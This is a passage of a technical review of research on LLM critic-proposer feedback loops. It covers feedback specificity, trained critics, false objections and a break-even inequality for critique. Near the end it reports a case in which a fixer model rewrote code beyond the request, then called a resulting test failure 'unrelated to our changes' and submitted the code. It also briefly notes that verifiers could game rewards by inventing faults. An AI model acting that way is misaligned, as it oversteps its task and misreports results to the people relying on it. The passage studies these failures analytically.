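Specific feedback beat generic feedback by only 1.5 points on code and 2.4 on acronyms. The paper's discussion describes the acronym result as a drop from 56.4 to 48.0 "without actionable feedback", but 48.0 is the score with no feedback at all. On acronyms and on sentiment reversal (rewriting a review so that its sentiment flips), generic feedback produced more than 70% of the gain that specific feedback achieved over no feedback. Specific feedback had a large advantage over generic feedback only on sentiment reversal, where the score is a preference rate rather than a count of correct outputs.

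The comparison also changes specificity and actionability together, so it can't show which one helped. It is reasonable evidence that some feedback is better than none, but weak evidence for the stronger claim that critics must be precise.

### Separating the ingredients

A newer experiment, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), tests specific and actionable feedback separately. A model planted one error in each of a set of good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a safety-critical detail. It also wrote three pieces of feedback on each answer: one that explained how to fix the error, one that only described the error, and one that only mentioned that there was an error. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the answers.

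| Feedback | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each additional element of the feedback raised the large model's score by about three points. The small model gained 6 points when the feedback described the error and another 15 when it also explained the fix, which suggests that the model could often recognise the described error but not work out how to fix it. Part of the 15-point gain comes from copying, because feedback that explains the fix can reveal the answer.

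Detailed feedback helps only when it addresses the answer under review. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise its own responses to writing tasks, which started with an average score of 72.33. The second draft gained 0.97 points without a critique and 1.01 with a fixed generic critique, so the generic comments added practically nothing. Critiques from a trained critic raised the gain to 2.78. When the researchers shuffled those critiques so that each response received one written for a different response, the gain fell to 0.55, which was less than with no critique, even though the critiques kept their precise tone and their suggestions.

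Chang and colleagues tested how much a critic's reasons matter by withholding them from the proposer, Qwen3-8B. They measured performance with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The proposer scored 19.03 on its own and 46.44 after one round with full critiques from a trained critic. When it received only the same critic's verdict, as "Incorrect; please try again" or "The answer is correct", it scored 18.50. It found more errors after a bare rejection but also made more unnecessary changes. Using an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B as the critic lowered the score to 15.87, even though there was no limit on the detail in its critiques.

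That gain may partly reflect what the trained critic knew about the task, because it had learned from thousands of corrected sentences that the proposer had not seen. When the proposer had trained on sentences from the same sources, the critiques raised its score only from 52.48 to 54.46.

More informative feedback sometimes lowers performance. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved more planning puzzles with richer feedback under two prompting methods, but fewer under a third, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two other models scored best when the program only saved their progress and prompted them again. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared a fixed warning with feedback that a model wrote for the situation. The written feedback slightly helped Qwen-3-8B under one form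 of intervention and made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse. Designers therefore have to test different levels of detail on the proposer that will receive the feedback.

### Training a critic on what happens next

Prompting a critic to be specific does little to ensure that its advice works. Several groups have instead trained critics on how the proposer responded to their critiques.

In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) run their method, Critique-Guided Improvement, in three simulated environments: an online shop, a set of school science tasks and a crafting game. At each step, the proposer suggests five possible actions. The critic assesses whether each action advances the task, whether the environment allows it and whether it wastes steps. It then grades the action from "very poor" to "excellent" and proposes a revision. The proposer reads all five critiques and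 writes the action it will take.

GPT-4 compared the proposer's actions with an expert's solution and wrote critiques in this format to serve as training examples. The researchers kept a critique only if the attempt then succeeded. They trained Llama-3-8B on the critiques they kept and used it as the critic for a copy of the same model without this training.

| Source of feedback | Average score over the three environments |
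| --- | --- |
| None | 12.65 |
| The proposer itself | 10.19 |
| A model that gives numerical scores | 23.64 |
| GPT-4o | 32.28 |
| The trained 8B critic | 61.44 |

GPT-4o wrote its critiques in the same format, so the format alone can't explain the difference. Knowledge of the environments probably explains much of it, as with the grammar critic. According to the paper, the science simulations used for training came from that environment's test set. If this isn't a writing error, the science score is too high. The trained critic beat GPT-4o by 39 points in the shop, where the paper mentions no such overlap.

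A more direct approach drops the expert and rewards the critic only for success. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained an adviser called Caddie that comments while an agent is still working. The procedure has four steps:

1. Stop an agent partway through a task and save the state.
2. Sample 16 pieces of advice from the adviser for that state.
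3. Let the agent, whose weights never change, finish the task once with each piece of advice.
4. Raise the probability of advice that scored above the group's average and lower the probability of the rest.

After training, the agent decided when to consult the adviser, up to three times per task. On questions that require chaining facts from 20 supplied passages, Qwen3-4B succeeded 21.56% of the time alone, 23.25% with an untrained copy of itself as adviser and 46.88% with the trained adviser. In text-based household games, the trained adviser raised its success rate from 23.79% to 49.72%. With advice from the much larger Kimi K3, it succeeded only 29.13% of the time on the questions and 30.22% in the games.

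The adviser was trained only on its effect on Qwen3-4B, but it raised Kimi K3's score on the same questions from 38.56% to 51.00%. When Kimi K3 advised itself, its score fell to 30.19%. The adviser's benefit varied by setting. When three larger agents searched Wikipedia instead of using supplied passages, they gained between 0.8 and 6.2 points. On a web research test, one version of the adviser lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score.

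The most helpful advice also varied with the agent. On the web research test, the small agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and did best when the adviser suggested a particular search. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and did best when told to stop and reply. These observations come from cases where the agents asked for help, so they don't prove that the advice caused the difference, but they fit the idea that no single style of critique suits every proposer.

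If an adviser is rewarded only for the agent's success and can solve the whole task from what it reads, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write out the solution for the agent to copy. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks that require further searches or actions, and warn against using it on self-contained mathematics. In the harassment example, such an adviser would learn to write "Change the label to 'not harassment'", and the proposer would only copy the answer. A fair test would then compare the pair with the adviser working alone.

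A related problem is that a proposer may improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a judge model that reads the task, first response, critique and revision together, then scores whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the proposer followed it and whether the targeted part improved. A critic trained on this score produced the gain of 2.78 points mentioned above. Training only on the quality of the revision produced a gain of 2.11, and training only on the quality of the critique produced 1.90. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the trained one, produced a gain of 1.49.

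### Good critiques that a small proposer cannot follow

The same researchers measured how well a critique's quality predicts its usefulness. Across 1,000 writing prompts, they replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the task, the first response and the proposer the same. A judge model rated each critique without seeing the revision. A separate rating, which they call adherence, measured how fully the revision followed the critique.

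One case concerns a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was to shape the plot and themes. A critic with 32 billion parameters scored 9.00 out of 10 for its critique, against 8.33 for one with 8 billion. But the 8-billion-parameter proposer scored 3.50 for adherence when following the larger critic and 8.75 when following the smaller one.

This happened because the smaller critic asked for additions that the proposer could make one at a time, such as a former rival and a stronger role for the mentor, while the larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The proposer adopted a few symbols and improved one exchange, but never connected the rival to the climax. For a report on quantum computing, the larger critic asked for named recent studies, and the proposer supplied citations with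 little grounding.

Kim and colleagues picked these cases to show the gap, which is much smaller on average. The table gives the change in score, on a 10-point scale, when the larger critic replaced the smaller one.

| Proposer | Critic's size | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain in the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
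| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B to 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

Adherence fell for only two of the five proposers, and the responses improved slightly more with the larger critic in every row, so the results don't support choosing a small critic for a small proposer. A better critique helped very little when the proposer stayed the same, but giving the same critique to a larger proposer raised adherence by 1.0 to 1.8 points and the gain in the response by 0.3 to 0.6.

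Training a critic for the specific proposer that will use its feedback can make that feedback more effective. One study tailored three critics to different proposers and used each critic's critiques to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points with the critic tailored to it, compared with 2.75 with the one tailored to Qwen3-4B and 2.29 with the one tailored to Llama-3.2-3B.

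### When the proposer has good feedback and still fails

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tried to measure how much of a loop's remaining error comes from the proposer by making the critic nearly perfect. Their critic, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the right answer, a full solution where one existed, and every earlier attempt. It explained what had gone wrong, and a filter masked the final answer if the critic revealed it. The loop ran for up to ten attempts and stopped as soon as the proposer answered correctly, so accuracy could not fall.

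The tests covered nine tasks, including competition maths, graduate-level science, trivia and multiplication. The proposers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Better feedback helped. With explanations, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on the competition maths, 26.7 points more than when the program only marked its answers wrong. On the graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5% with explanations, 10.6 points more than without them.

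Accuracy nevertheless levelled off, usually after two to four attempts, below the level that Jiang and colleagues estimated a model would reach if it took in all the feedback. Even the best proposers ended 15–25% short of that level on the competition maths and 3–8% short on the science. No model exceeded 20% accuracy on a task that applied hexadecimal rules to multiplication.

The researchers then used another model, o4-mini, to sort the questions that the two Claude versions never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to resistance, the researchers' term for a proposer failing to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed at most 30.8% to the feedback itself. Two people checked a sample and agreed with the sorting 96% of the time. Some of the percentages rest on very few questions. For example, the 85.7% to 14.3% split on the science test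 would fit six questions against one.

Jiang and colleagues tested four explanations for resistance and found little support for any of them:

- Overconfidence. The probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict how much it improved.
- Familiarity. Models were no more stubborn about people and things with heavily visited Wikipedia pages.
- Complexity. Questions that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
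- Hard questions. Different models got stuck on different questions.

Forcing models to vary their answers helped somewhat. Making the sampling more random with each attempt did little alone. It worked better when the model also generated 25 answers and the program discarded any that had already failed, though accuracy still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options even after feedback that those options were wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a stronger form of this repetition in small agents, which became more likely to repeat a failed call once the record included the call and its error message.

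"Resistance" seems too broad a label, judging by one of the paper's examples. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama-4-Scout answered wheat, which the answer key counts as wrong. The critic replied at length that the model had focused on one crop without identifying the earlier one that started the revolution, and suggested reviewing the historical timeline. The model answered wheat again. The critique identified the faulty step and suggested an action, but it contained no new fact and the model had no timeline to consult, so the model couldn't correct its answer unless it had already learned the right one. The sorting prompt told o4-mini to blame the feedback when it was too vague to help, but cases like this still counted against the proposer.

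### A more favourable result with users' feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion from feedback that people wrote in real conversations with chatbots. They removed personal preferences, such as a request to make a recipe vegan, and kept complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

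These figures are less reliable than those from planted errors. A judge model decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and its agreement with a human check was poor on the real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) In the planted-error test, feedback that explained the fix raised the large model from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one from 42.7% to 77.9% across all 2,000 answers. The feedback in the real conversations also came from people who knew what they wanted, so those figures don't show that a critic model would have noticed the same problems.

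The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Jiang and colleagues measured the errors that remained after ten attempts on questions the proposer had got wrong, with the answer hidden. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the improvement from a single revision, on issues that the large model could often fix unaided, and their feedback on planted errors included the fix. Feedback can help a great deal under those conditions and still leave some persistent errors. In the real conversations, it produced a net reduction of about 63% in the large model's failures and 36% in the small model's. The small model gained more points because it had more failures to fix, but it used the feedback less often.

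Training can improve or weaken a proposer's ability to use a critic's feedback. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on expert solutions, its average score without a critic rose from 12.65 to 51.66. With the trained critic's help it scored 62.21, barely above the 61.44 it had scored with the same help before training. In the online shop, the critic slightly lowered the trained proposer's score, from 76.12 to 74.68. They next added examples of critiques paired with the actions that had followed them in successful attempts. After one cycle of this training, the proposer scored 68.50 with the critic's help, but only 50.37 when they left those pairs out. After three cycles it scored 74.20.

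### Auditing the reply, one demand at a time

A final score doesn't show whether the critic gave poor advice or the proposer ignored good advice. Asking a judge model to pick the better of two revisions is also risky. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the one made without it didn't. For the large model's revisions, the judge preferred the fixed version in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. It seemed to favour revisions with improved style. Judges did worst on problems that similar models couldn't fix without help, which are the ones where feedback matters most.

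Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, used a more detailed check on a loop that proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings. A judge model split each critique into its separate demands and gave the proposer's response to each one of four labels:

- Answered: the proposer addresses the demand and gives a reason or evidence for refusing it.
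- Conceded: the proposer withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim.
- Partly met: the proposer takes up the demand but leaves some of it undone, for example by admitting an error without supplying a replacement.
- Dropped: the proposer never takes it up.

The judge was told to ignore which side was scientifically right. Of 332 demands, the proposer conceded 61%, answered 27%, partly met 9% and dropped 3%, so by this measure it rarely ignored the critic. Nobody had established which explanations were true, so it is unknown whether the proposer should have conceded so often. Models do concede too readily in other settings. A chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gave up 22–32% of its right answers when told that they were wrong, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

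To diagnose a loop, the audit also needs to label whether each of the critic's demands was correct. Where right answers are available, a person or a stronger model can add this second label to a sample of exchanges.

| Response | The demand was correct | The demand was false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceded | Good use of feedback, if the answer changed too | Possible capitulation |
| Answered | The proposer argued its way out of a real fault | A sound defence |
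| Partly met | The missing part may have been out of reach | Some damage is possible |
| Dropped | Wasted feedback | No harm yet, but the critic may raise it again |

In the first round of the harassment example, the proposer accepted the critic's correct demand to change its label. In the second, it answered the false objection that the post named the man. If the critic had also asked it to cite the three messages, the proposer could have changed the label without citing them, and the demand would count as partly met. If such cases recur, the designer should give the proposer access to the messages or stop the critic from asking for them.

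The audit should cover the revised answer as well as the reply, since a proposer can write "good point, corrected" and leave the answer unchanged. Kim and colleagues' adherence rating measures whether the revision addresses the main requests, carries them out fully, keeps to their intended meaning and goes beyond cosmetic edits.

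## False objections to correct work

A false objection does no harm if the proposer can see that it is false, as with the claim that the harassment post named someone. Many invented faults are harder to dismiss. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, records a case from a geometry problem about circles through sets of three points:

1. The proposer counted 17 sets of points, each defining its own circle, and answered 17, which was correct.
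2. The critic, a second copy of the same model, objected that the circles would not all be distinct. It cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles that did not support the objection.
3. The proposer accepted the objection and looked for a smaller number.
4. It changed its answer to 7.

When a question has one right answer, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. In Tanveer's test, this critic rejected 18 correct answers, and the proposer changed three of them. The harm was small only because the proposer kept the other 15. If it had changed all 18, its final accuracy would have been 43% instead of 58%.

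Other studies also found false objections to correct work. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) had models criticise their own figures for compounds' formation energies. Revision corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an agent for open mathematical problems, the critic rejected one proof at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

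### Worse workflows, better error detection

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, studied false objections in data cleaning at Meta. In their main task, a model reads a small table and a purpose, such as putting phone numbers into one format, and writes a sequence of cleaning operations. A critic checks each operation against the table and asks for changes, for up to three rounds. The score, factual consistency, is the share of operations that target existing columns.

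| Proposer | Tasks | Alone | With a critic | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 0.871 | 0.855 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 0.796 | 0.667 | −12.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 50 | 0.912 | 0.785 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.645 | −15.5 |

All four models did worse with a critic and used four to seven times as many tokens. None of these losses was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but in a later run on 84 tasks Claude's score fell significantly, from 0.814 to 0.743.

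The score is also a narrow measure. When a program ran Claude's workflows and skipped operations that failed, 89.4% of the cells in the resulting tables were correct without the critic and 89.9% with it. The critic raised the number of workflows with a perfect consistency score from 22 to 28, but two scored zero, compared with none before. For Claude, the critic made results more variable without making the cleaned data worse on average.

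The result was very different when Claude had to find the wrong cells in 100 tables with planted errors. Adding a critic raised its F1 from 0.191 to 0.465, with better results on 80 tables and worse results on 11. Precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685 and recall from 0.172 to 0.441. Parmar and colleagues credit the critic with removing false alarms. The exchange must also have led Claude to errors it had missed, because removing flags can't raise recall.

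A vote over five of Claude's answers scored only 0.176, so the gain did not come from drawing more samples, though the vote used less than half as many tokens as the critique loop. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 improved by about 7 points each. Gemini scored 0.388 with a critic and, when given stricter formatting instructions, 0.374 alone. Without those instructions, it appeared to gain 31 points from the critic because the scoring program couldn't read the format of most of the answers it gave alone.

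Parmar and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it can check each output separately against the source. The earlier results suggest that critics help with finding errors and hurt when the model has to produce something, but further tests on the same tables showed that this division is too simple. When Claude had to correct many cells, which also means producing new content, the critic raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467. On a task with a single summary output for each table, it lowered accuracy from 92% to 77%. When Claude has to fill in a missing value, the critic can't reliably check the answer against the table, because the right value may appear nowhere in it. On 50 such questions, the critic led Claude to correct one wrong answer and change seven right answers to wrong ones.

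### What the proposer did with the objections

Transcripts of 50 workflow tasks show how the harm came about. The critic raised 23.5 points per task, and Claude agreed with 95.3% of them. Its workflows grew from about 10 operations to 13. Only 48.1% of the operations added during the exchange addressed a real problem in the data, and the rest had no basis in it.

The critic rarely caused Claude to overlook real problems, and Claude's workflows still covered about 79% of the columns that needed cleaning. But the share of targeted columns that needed cleaning fell from 46.1% to 35.3%, because Claude cleaned more columns that had nothing wrong with them.

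Parmar and colleagues found that the critic did the most harm on tasks that Claude had handled well alone. Scores fell by 6.3 points where Claude had started at 0.95 or above, and rose by 3.2 points where it had started below 0.60. This fits their account, since a false objection can do more damage to better work. However, some of this pattern would appear even if the critic changed scores at random, because a score near the maximum can hardly rise.

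### Six prompts for the critic

Rewriting the critic's instructions is a natural response to false objections. Parmar and colleagues tried six versions, ranging from an adversarial prompt, which told the critic to find errors and challenge every claim, to a minimal prompt with almost no instructions. The table shows the change in points compared with Claude working alone.

| Critic's prompt | Writing workflows | Filling in missing values | Finding wrong cells | Questions about errors |
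| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial wording removed | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9 | +1.0 |
| Factual verification | −2.9 | −1.5 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Constructive collaborator | −2.8 | −1.5 | +27.2 | +4.0 |
| Checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 | 0.0 |
| Minimal | +1.1 | −6.5 | +22.6 | −16.0 |

No prompt helped on all four tasks, and removing the adversarial wording did not prevent the harm to workflows. The researchers conclude that the harm comes from the structure of the task and that no wording can remove it. The table does not support so strong a claim, because two prompts slightly raised the workflow score, some figures come from only 20 tasks, and only the gains in finding wrong cells were statistically significant.

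The checklist prompt told the critic to check whether each value existed in the table. This rule is reasonable when looking for errors, but it made the critic reject 66.3% of valid answers when applied to missing values.

### When rescue exceeds damage

Parmar and colleagues summarise the trade-off in an inequality with three quantities:

- p_g is the share of the proposer's items that are right before the critique.
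- p_c is the critic's accuracy, the share of items that it judges correctly.
- p_r is the chance that the proposer repairs a wrong item once the critic has caught it.

Suppose that the proposer follows every objection and that following a false one always spoils the item. A share 1 − p_g of the items are wrong. The critic catches a fraction p_c of these, and the proposer repairs a fraction p_r of those it catches, so the share rescued is (1 − p_g) × p_c × p_r. Of the share p_g that are right, the critic wrongly rejects a fraction 1 − p_c, so the share damaged is p_g × (1 − p_c). The round helps if

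(1 − p_g) × p_c × p_r > p_g × (1 − p_c)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p_g)(1 − p_c) gives a form that is easier to use:

p_c / (1 − p_c) × p_r > p_g / (1 − p_g)

The left side is the odds that the critic is right, reduced by the difficulty of repair. The right side is the odds that the proposer was already right.

A critic that judges 80% of items correctly can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. In the first case, the proposer has flagged 1,000 table cells as errors and the critic reviews the flags. Repair is certain because the proposer only has to remove a false flag. In the second case, the proposer has written 1,000 workflow operations, and p_r is 0.2, Parmar and colleagues' rough estimate for open-ended tasks.

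| | Flagged cells | Workflow operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right at the start | 400 | 850 |
| Wrong items that the critic catches | 480 | 120 |
| Rescued | 480 | 24 |
| Damaged | 80 | 170 |
| Right after the round | 800 | 704 |

To break even on the workflows, the critic would have to judge 96.6% of the operations correctly. The required accuracy may be even higher, because later operations depend on earlier ones. Parmar and colleagues estimate that each bad critique corrupted about 1.3 operations.

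The inequality is a special case of the earlier recurrence. A right item stays right with probability p_c, so p_c plays the part of CL. A wrong item becomes right with probability p_c × p_r, which plays the part of CS. The inequality therefore holds exactly when the proposer starts below the loop's limit:

A* = p_c × p_r / (1 − p_c + p_c × p_r)

This limit is 80% for the flagged cells and 44.4% for the workflow operations.

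A proposer that follows only a fraction α of the objections, chosen without regard to merit, corrects wrong answers and spoils correct ones at α times the rate of a proposer that follows them all. The α cancels out of the accuracy that the loop approaches over many rounds, so refusing objections indiscriminately only slows convergence. To raise that limit, the proposer must refuse false objections more often than true ones.

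### Testing the condition

According to Parmar and colleagues, the inequality predicts whether a critic helps or hurts on all nine of their task types. They also applied it to 19 published comparisons and found none in which it wrongly predicted a benefit. These claims are weaker than they sound, because the study gives numbers for p_g and rough values for p_r but labels the critic's accuracy only "high" or "low", which isn't enough to calculate the inequality. For example, Claude alone was right 98% of the time when deciding whether two records describe the same thing. A critic would have to be right more than 98% of the time to help, and a "high" accuracy might be above or below that.

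The study gives p_c a value in two places. For finding wrong cells, it uses 0.685, which is the proposer's precision after the exchange and so is part of the result that p_c is meant to predict. For workflows, it uses 0.481, which is the share of added operations that had a basis in the data, not the share of operations that the critic judged correctly. The inequality explains the results well, but a proper test would measure the critic's accuracy first and then predict the outcome.

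The other weakness is that p_c stands for two abilities, catching errors and leaving correct work alone. Tanveer measured them separately. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems, 52 of them correctly, and three critics reviewed the same answers. After a rejection, the proposer could revise once.

| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Judged correctly overall | Rescued | Damaged |
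| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 34 of 52 | 75% | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 51 of 52 | 78% | 12 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 52 of 52 | 54% | 0 | 0 |

The first two critics have almost the same overall accuracy, but one rejected 18 correct answers and the other only 1. With the first critic's figures, the inequality predicts a loss of about 5 points, but accuracy rose by 6. That rise was not statistically significant, unlike the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b. The second critic's ability to catch errors may also be understated, because a usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews and Tanveer counted these as acceptances.

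Agents that check their work by running commands show a similar imbalance. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, reconstructed the first complete solution that each of ten agents produced and compared its correctness with the result of the agent's own check. The checks passed 90.25% of the correct solutions but caught only 61.43% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they caught.

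Polat and colleagues avoid the problem by using four separate rates. In their version, a round helps if

e × d × r > (1 − e) × f × b

where e is the share of answers that are wrong at the start, d is the chance that the critic flags a wrong answer, and r is the chance that the proposer then repairs it. On the other side, f is the chance that the critic flags a right answer and b is the chance that the proposer then breaks it. In the terms of the recurrence, CS is d × r and CL is 1 − f × b. Tanveer's first critic had a high f, but b was only 3 in 18, which is why it did little damage.

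This version is exact because it only counts where the answers went, so its predictions are only as good as the advance estimates of the four rates. Any one of these rates can spoil the result. In one of Polat and colleagues' tests, a detector flagged an answer whenever repeated samples disagreed. It raised the share of formation-energy errors caught from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, the detector also flagged 94% of the correct answers, and it gave the models no reference value for repairing an answer.

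Correcting the error is often the weak step when models revise answers in mathematics and science. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports that when models changed their answers during peer debate or self-correction, between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong, depending on the model and the test. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy, but it means that a critic can be right about an error without the answer improving.

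### Evidence before agreement

Parmar and colleagues tried two remedies on the workflow task. In one, they gave the critic a sandbox where it could write and run code on the data table to test an objection before raising it. In the other, they told the proposer to act only on objections that cited specific evidence in the data. The table below gives Claude's factual consistency.

| Arrangement | Score |
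| --- | --- |
| Proposer alone | 0.814 |
| Proposer alone, checking its work with code | 0.801 |
| Critic without code | 0.743 |
| Critic with code | 0.817 |
| Critic with code, proposer requires evidence | 0.867 |

Letting the critic run code removed the loss but produced almost no gain. Also requiring evidence raised Claude's score to 5.3 points above its result alone, a statistically significant gain. The evidence requirement cut Claude's agreement with the text-only adversarial critic from 95.3% to 60.3%. Claude mainly rejected unsupported objections, whereas a generally stubborn model would not be so selective. However, the requirement never produced a significant gain with critics that could not run code.

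Qwen3 accepted only about 60% of the objections even without being told to ask for evidence. Its score fell from 0.907 to 0.793 when the critic had no code and rose to 0.930 when the critic had code.

The researchers say the experiment proves that a separate critic is essential, since the proposer gained nothing from the sandbox on its own. But the best-scoring arrangement also included the evidence requirement, which they did not try on a proposer working alone. The two arrangements that added only code are a fairer comparison, and their scores differ little (0.801 and 0.817). A simpler check might also achieve much of the same gain. The score counts operations on columns that exist, so an ordinary program could compare each operation with the list of column names, as Parmar and colleagues recommend for real systems.

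Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for a test. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a study of AI-assisted searches for software flaws, more than 80 agents endorsed a false claim of a security hole in the OpenSSL encryption library, including some assigned specifically to attack such claims. A single practical test refuted it.

A test can still produce false objections if it applies the wrong standard. Polat and colleagues' program checked models' figures for the band gap, a property of materials, against a reference database and flagged 116 errors. In 107 of these cases, the model had given a correct experimental value, but the database held values from a theoretical method that is known to underestimate the band gap.

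### A second check on each alleged error

Critics that list many possible faults also make it more likely that correct work will be rejected. Suppose that a program rejects a solution if any one objection survives review, and that each invented objection has an independent 5% chance of surviving. If a critic invents ten objections to a correct solution, the program will reject it about 40% of the time. The program therefore has to check each objection strictly.

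Several systems for mathematics check whether the critic's objections are valid. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reviews the critic's list of errors before the proposer sees it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a second verifier to judge whether the faults the first one reports exist. Without the second verifier, the first could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults.

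The most thorough test of the idea is OSVerify, a system for checking proofs that Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed for situations where experts can read only a few of the proofs that models produce. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into halves and then quarters, where the text is long enough.
2. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full proof in view.
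3. A second model, the validator, reads the problem, the proof and one alleged error, and decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each alleged error.
4. The program rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold.

The design assumes that judging one alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues compared the design with a vote over 16 verdicts on the whole proof, using gpt-oss-120b for both. They set the thresholds so that each method rejected at most 5% of valid proofs, then measured the percentage of invalid proofs each rejected.

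| Proofs | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify, written by models | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval, research level | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

The difference matters most when valid proofs are rare. If 5% of the Putnam proofs were valid, an expert would read about 13 proofs for each valid one after the vote, 7 after OSVerify and 3 after OSVerify with the trained validator. OSVerify makes more model calls than the vote, but on the research-level proofs it still did better when both used the same number of tokens.

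Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs they tested on, so the false-rejection rate could exceed 5% on new proofs. They measured how well OSVerify filters proofs, but not how much a proposer would gain from seeing only the objections the validator confirmed.

They then ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, although the main conclusions still held after correction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), by one of OSVerify's designers, adds the case of a paper in number theory on the Manin constant, in which OSVerify found an error after twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had found none. These cases show that the system can find real errors in difficult work, but they don't measure how often it reports errors that aren't there.

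### When a true objection spoils correct code

A proposer can damage correct work even when responding to a reasonable request. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* reports the company's own test from April 2026. One agent wrote a fix for a software bug, a second reviewed it, and a third, the "fixer", acted on the comments. The average score across the tasks did not change significantly.

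In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser read colours. The reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which nobody had mentioned. An existing test then failed. Sonnet wrote that the failure was "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the code.

Imbue calls this overreach. To see how common it was, the company took 15 tasks whose code already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight, asking for more tests on six and raising possible logic faults on two. After the fixer acted on the comments, the result for one task was worse. Fifteen tasks are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the result shows a kind of damage that Parmar and colleagues' inequality leaves out, because it includes damage only when the critic is wrong.

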